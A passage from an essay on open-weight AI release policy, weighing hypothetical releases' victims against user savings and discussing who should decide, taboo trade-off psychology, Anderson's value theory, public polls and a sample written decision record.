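Suppose a developer publishes filtered weights for its first image model under a licence that permits all lawful modification. This release leads to 600 victims and saves users $36 million. The developer finds hosted access neither better nor worse, so it offers its second model only through hosted access, which leads to 100 victims and saves users $15 million. For its third model, it returns to filtered weights, but with a weaker filter, higher costs for users and a more restrictive licence. This release leads to 650 victims and saves users $34 million. The developer finds this neither better nor worse than hosted access, so this choice also seems permissible.

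The third release is worse than the first on every count, so the developer would never have chosen it after comparing the two directly. The developer could even pay to return to its original policy and then repeat the same cycle.

One reply is that whatever makes an option worth choosing can also be a reason to stay with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hsieh's argument that someone who keeps switching between law and music has misunderstood what makes a career valuable, because success takes continued effort. Open weights are similar, since people who build tools on a model's weights lose much of that work if the developer abandons the policy a year later. But the argument applies less to the people in the pictures, who don't benefit from the developer's consistency itself.

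Broome points out that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any worse career in music. She may change her mind later, but she must then disown her earlier choice. Endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. By this standard, the developer may go back to open weights if it now thinks hosted access was a mistake, but it can't say that all three decisions were right.

Commitment doesn't guarantee that later choices will be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a way to make sure that people stick to a choice when they face it again, but in *Hard Choices*, Chang says that a commitment doesn't bind us in the future and that we can undo it in the next moment. A developer that makes new commitments with each model could still cycle through the same options.

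A simpler safeguard is to compare each new option with the ones the developer chose or turned down before, as well as with the current policy. If an earlier option is still available, at least as good on every count and better on at least one, the developer should not choose the new one. This test would have excluded the third release without requiring the developer to put a price on a violation or adopt a theory of parity. It works less well when different companies or successive governments make the choices, because each may compare its option only with the one immediately before.

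## Who may set the weights, and how to record the decision

When a range of values for preventing a violation is reasonable, someone has to choose one. For Release A the choice often makes no difference, because the filtered weights are the best option over a wide range. But above about $42,000 per violation, before counting private use, hosted access becomes the better option, so a company whose users want the weights has a motive to choose a lower value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even for models too weak to be dangerous, whether the benefits of openness outweigh the added risk depends on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk, so it matters who they are.

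### Developers, legislators, experts and citizens

There is a good case for leaving the choice to developers. A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can decide in days. The model is also the developer's own work, and requiring permission would restrict what the developer may publish. Separate developers can try different methods, such as Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, and others can copy what works, whereas a single regulator's mistake would affect everyone.

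But this variety is dangerous when nobody can recall a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, so the most permissive developer decides for all of them. If ten developers could each publish a model that ought to stay closed, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even if every developer is careful and means well.

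Developers on both sides also have money at stake. Open models do about a third of the work but earn only 4% of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore gains if governments restrict open ones. NVIDIA, which argues for openness in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, sells the chips people need to run models themselves. These interests are a reason to have someone else check both sides' arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

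Accountability is weak too. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm. A developer can therefore benefit from a release while other people suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

Legislators answer to victims as well as users, and voters can remove them, but they are slower and know less about the technology. New York's RAISE Act becomes enforceable nine months after the governor signed its amendments. Open models now take less time than that to catch up with closed ones on tests of cyber capability. Legislators also hear more from organised companies than from people who don't yet know they will be victims.

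Expert bodies are the best judges of whether a filter would leave 600 victims or 1,500, but their expertise does not settle how much weight a violation should carry. Özcan and colleagues would have evaluators both assess systems and define safety thresholds, but defining a threshold involves deciding how much risk other people should bear. Experts can work out what a threshold would mean in practice, and someone with a public mandate should choose it.

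A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Most members have no financial interest in the result, and they have time to learn. But nobody elected them, an assembly takes months, and its influence depends on what the organisers let it decide. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which residents and community groups proposed 634 ideas about good public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and the researchers trained an image model on majority votes between pairs of pictures. Participants often gave a neutral judgement between two pictures, which a forced choice would not record. Similarly, if the organisers of an assembly on Release A offered only "open" and "closed", members would not consider the filtered weights.

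It makes sense for legislators to set the limits, including the acceptable range of values and any cap on the total risk from open models. They can take advice from an assembly when there is time. Independent experts can check the estimates, and the developer can then choose values within the range and publish its reasons. This division of work would partly meet Greenblatt's demand for an impartial and legitimate decision-maker and keep most ordinary releases quick.

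### Anger at the trade itself

Whoever decides will have to tell the public what was given up and what was gained in return, and people may object to making such a trade at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred values.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge routine purchases, such as food or a house, and taboo trades in things like votes, body parts and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, the students' outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones, though libertarians expressed little outrage at either. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were also more willing to volunteer against a proposal to legalise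 the sale of adoption rights if they had just been thinking about taboo trades.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In a tragic version, Robert had one liver for two dying boys. Some participants read that the decision was quick and easy, others that it was slow and difficult.

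| Robert's decision | Outrage if quick | Outrage if slow |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of spending the money elsewhere | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money elsewhere | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chooses between two boys (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants resented Robert for thinking hard about money and a child's life, even when he saved the child. When two lives were at stake, they preferred him to think hard. Careful weighing may therefore not earn public trust. A developer that says it gave up $4 million of its users' savings to spare 1,400 people may anger some readers simply because it compared the two.

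Politicians run a similar risk. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about this research, describes a study of how students reacted to politicians' arguments about abortion. Students trusted a politician on their own side less when the politician explained the trade-off more fully. Fuller explanations gained little approval from students on the other side, though they did help with those who were deeply torn. Officials therefore have a motive to deny that they are making trade-offs.

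They can also describe the trade differently. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. According to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, one technique is to speak of "costs and benefits" instead of money and sacred values, and another is to stress that the exchange is a dire necessity. For example, people are more willing to sell their organs if told this is the only way to save lives.

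These two techniques help show whether the anger is moral insight or bias. A reframing is a good reason for people to change their minds only if it reveals something true about the options that they had overlooked. Calling users' savings "benefits" changes no fact about Release A, so anyone who changes their verdict because of it is responding to the wording. Learning that the release would save patients is a good reason to reconsider, if that is true.

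The offence people take at such trades may also reflect insight. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace it to the relationships that the trades violate. Someone who needs a week to decide whether to betray a friend for money reveals something about the friendship, even if they decide not to. But a regulator, unlike a friend, has duties to everyone the release affects, not only the victims, and it would probably neglect some of those duties if it decided instantly.

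Not all the opposition rests on fears about consequences. *Tetlock and Taboo* describes research in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoptions. Opposition fell to 60% when the researchers asked them to suppose that poor people had vouchers and a guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. The people who changed their minds had presumably worried about exploitation or thought there were better alternatives. The result can't show whether the rest held a sound principle or just felt disgust.

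The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* warns that a sacred value lets people skip the weighing and still feel justified. Skipping it is harder to keep up when a lot is at stake. *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) points out that most of the research concerns low stakes, and that nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Anger at a proposed trade-off is a good sign that a stake is not an ordinary commodity, but it is a poor guide to how much of something else to give up for it.

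### Elizabeth Anderson on different ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains more systematically why money can be the wrong response. She argues that goods differ in how we should value them, not only in how much. We use a tool, respect a person and love a friend. Treating a woman's body as material for other people's use therefore values her in the wrong way, and a higher price would not correct that.

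Anderson also distinguishes what people do as customers from what they do as citizens. Customers can express dissatisfaction by going elsewhere, without giving a reason. Citizens have to justify shared rules to each other, and Anderson thinks questions such as public safety should be settled that way, not by adding up what individuals would pay. The distinction fits Release A well. A user who dislikes a hosted image editor can switch to another, but a woman whose photograph is online was never a customer, so the developer may hear nothing from her unless a public process includes her.

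The usual reply is that deliberation still ends in a trade-off. The legislature must permit or forbid the filtered weights, and if it permits them, 500 people a year suffer a wrong that hosted access would have prevented. Anderson can answer, much as Bayefsky does, that choosing an option is different from calculating how much harm its benefits are worth. The legislature may permit the weights because it thinks adults should be free to use their own computers unsupervised, without believing that this freedom is worth some number of violations.

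That is a fair description of its reasons, but when the next model comes along, the legislature will have to say whether the same freedom would justify 700 more victims, or 5,000. Deliberation can improve the answer by exposing bad arguments and letting victims correct a misleading description of the harm, but the legislature still has to give one.

### What surveys have asked the public

No survey or citizens' assembly from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether people would accept more victims of intimate imagery, or a higher chance of an epidemic, in exchange for open models. The available surveys ask broader questions.

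For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulations for AI in workplaces, policing or war. They chose regulations meant to strengthen safety 12 percentage points more often than ones meant to strengthen innovation. Safety was favored in every country, although the difference in China was not statistically significant. Respondents overall also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms, but this preference was only about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. The regulations included no figures, so the results don't show how much innovation people would give up for a given gain in safety.

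Americans appear much less willing to leave the decision to companies. In a November poll of 2,257 likely voters for an advocacy group, reported in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 86% said developers should have to meet national safety standards before releasing advanced models. Only 7% would let developers decide whether their own models were safe enough. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

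Answers in the AIPI poll also depended heavily on the alternatives offered. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% favoured temporarily banning AI systems more powerful than existing ones, but only 21% did when the other option was mandatory safety measures. On a question closer to open weights, 71% cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies, while 17% cared more about giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Published weights are available to everyone, including enemies, but the question didn't mention them or the drawbacks of keeping models closed.

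People are more divided about AI as a whole. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 Americans in which 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. This doesn't contradict the other polls, because someone can want strict safety rules and still think AI is worth having.

The closest to a deliberative exercise was the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which questioned 1,202 US adults. According to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. This is better evidence than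 answers to a bare yes-or-no question, but respondents filled in a questionnaire rather than discussing the choice with the people it would hurt.

In a more useful survey, respondents would read about the filtered and hosted versions of Release A, then judge whether sparing 500 people a year is worth $105 per user and the loss of private use. Even so, a majority vote shouldn't settle the matter. If 2,000 of 100 million exposed people become victims each year, a random sample of 2,000 exposed people would include an average of only 0.04 victims from that year, so organisers would have to invite victims deliberately.

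### A written record of the decision

Any decision-maker can explain its decision in a short document that others can check. Mushkani argues that an AI system may simplify contested ideas if its scope is limited, its reasons are documented, known alternatives and dissent stay on record, and the people affected can seek revision or appeal. These conditions are sensible for a release decision too. The record should state who decided, what they stood to gain and who disagreed.

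A useful example for recording the stakes is *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which lists benefits and risks side by side for each form of access and examines who can really use what a developer makes available. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, for instance, took at least $200,000 worth of chips. If a record lists private use for everyone as a benefit of a large model, it should also include how many people could afford to run that model.

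Here is a brief version for the two invented releases. It assumes that the decision-maker publishes Release B and the filtered weights of Release A.

| Entry | Release A, filtered weights | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes each year, compared with no release | 600 victims; $36 million saved by 200,000 users; private use and modification | A 1 in 10,000 chance of one million deaths; $5 billion saved by 50 million users; work by 300 research groups; private use and modification |
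| Limits applied | Unfiltered weights ruled out, because a much safer version keeps nearly all lawful uses; no files for depicting particular people | No safer version available; total risk from all open models must stay under a public cap |
| Measures tried, and what they left out | Dollars omit dignity and private use; deaths omit all the victims; healthy years omit wrongs the victim never discovers | Dollars omit research and private use; deaths omit the savings too |
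| Range that supports the choice | $2,900 to $42,000 per violation prevented, or up to $62,000 if private use is worth $10 million a year | Up to $50 million per death prevented; at $10 million, a yearly chance below 1 in 2,000 |
| What was sacrificed | Protection for 500 people whom hosted access would have spared; $4 million in savings compared with unfiltered weights | 100 expected deaths a year, with the risk falling on everyone, including people who gain nothing |
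| What would reopen the question | A weaker filter than forecast; hosted access that preserves more of the savings | A laboratory trial showing that current models help novices much more; a higher estimate of the death toll |

Reopening the question can't bring back published model weights. For Release A, it could change the next model, lead hosts to remove abusive versions, and free up money to help victims. For Release B, most checks have to come before publication. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the model's use of tools, or how it will be released. They also advise reporting wider uncertainty for open models, because nobody knows how well their safeguards will survive further training.

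Two reasonable judges could accept every figure for Release A and still disagree about whether to publish the weights. Suppose both value private use at $10 million a year, but one values preventing a violation at $30,000 and publishes the filtered weights, while the other values it at $100,000 and allows only hosted access. The first judge should acknowledge that something is still owed to the 500 additional victims, and the second that 200,000 people have lost a freedom most of them would never have abused.

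For Release B, one judge adds up the users' savings, finds that they outweigh the expected deaths, and publishes. The other refuses, believing that no number of $100 savings can outweigh even a small chance of so many deaths. More testing wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether small gains should add up at all. Testing could resolve a dispute between the first judge and one who also adds up the gains but refuses because she thinks the epidemic has a 5% chance of killing 100 million people. If better evidence ruled out a death toll that high, she would have to publish.
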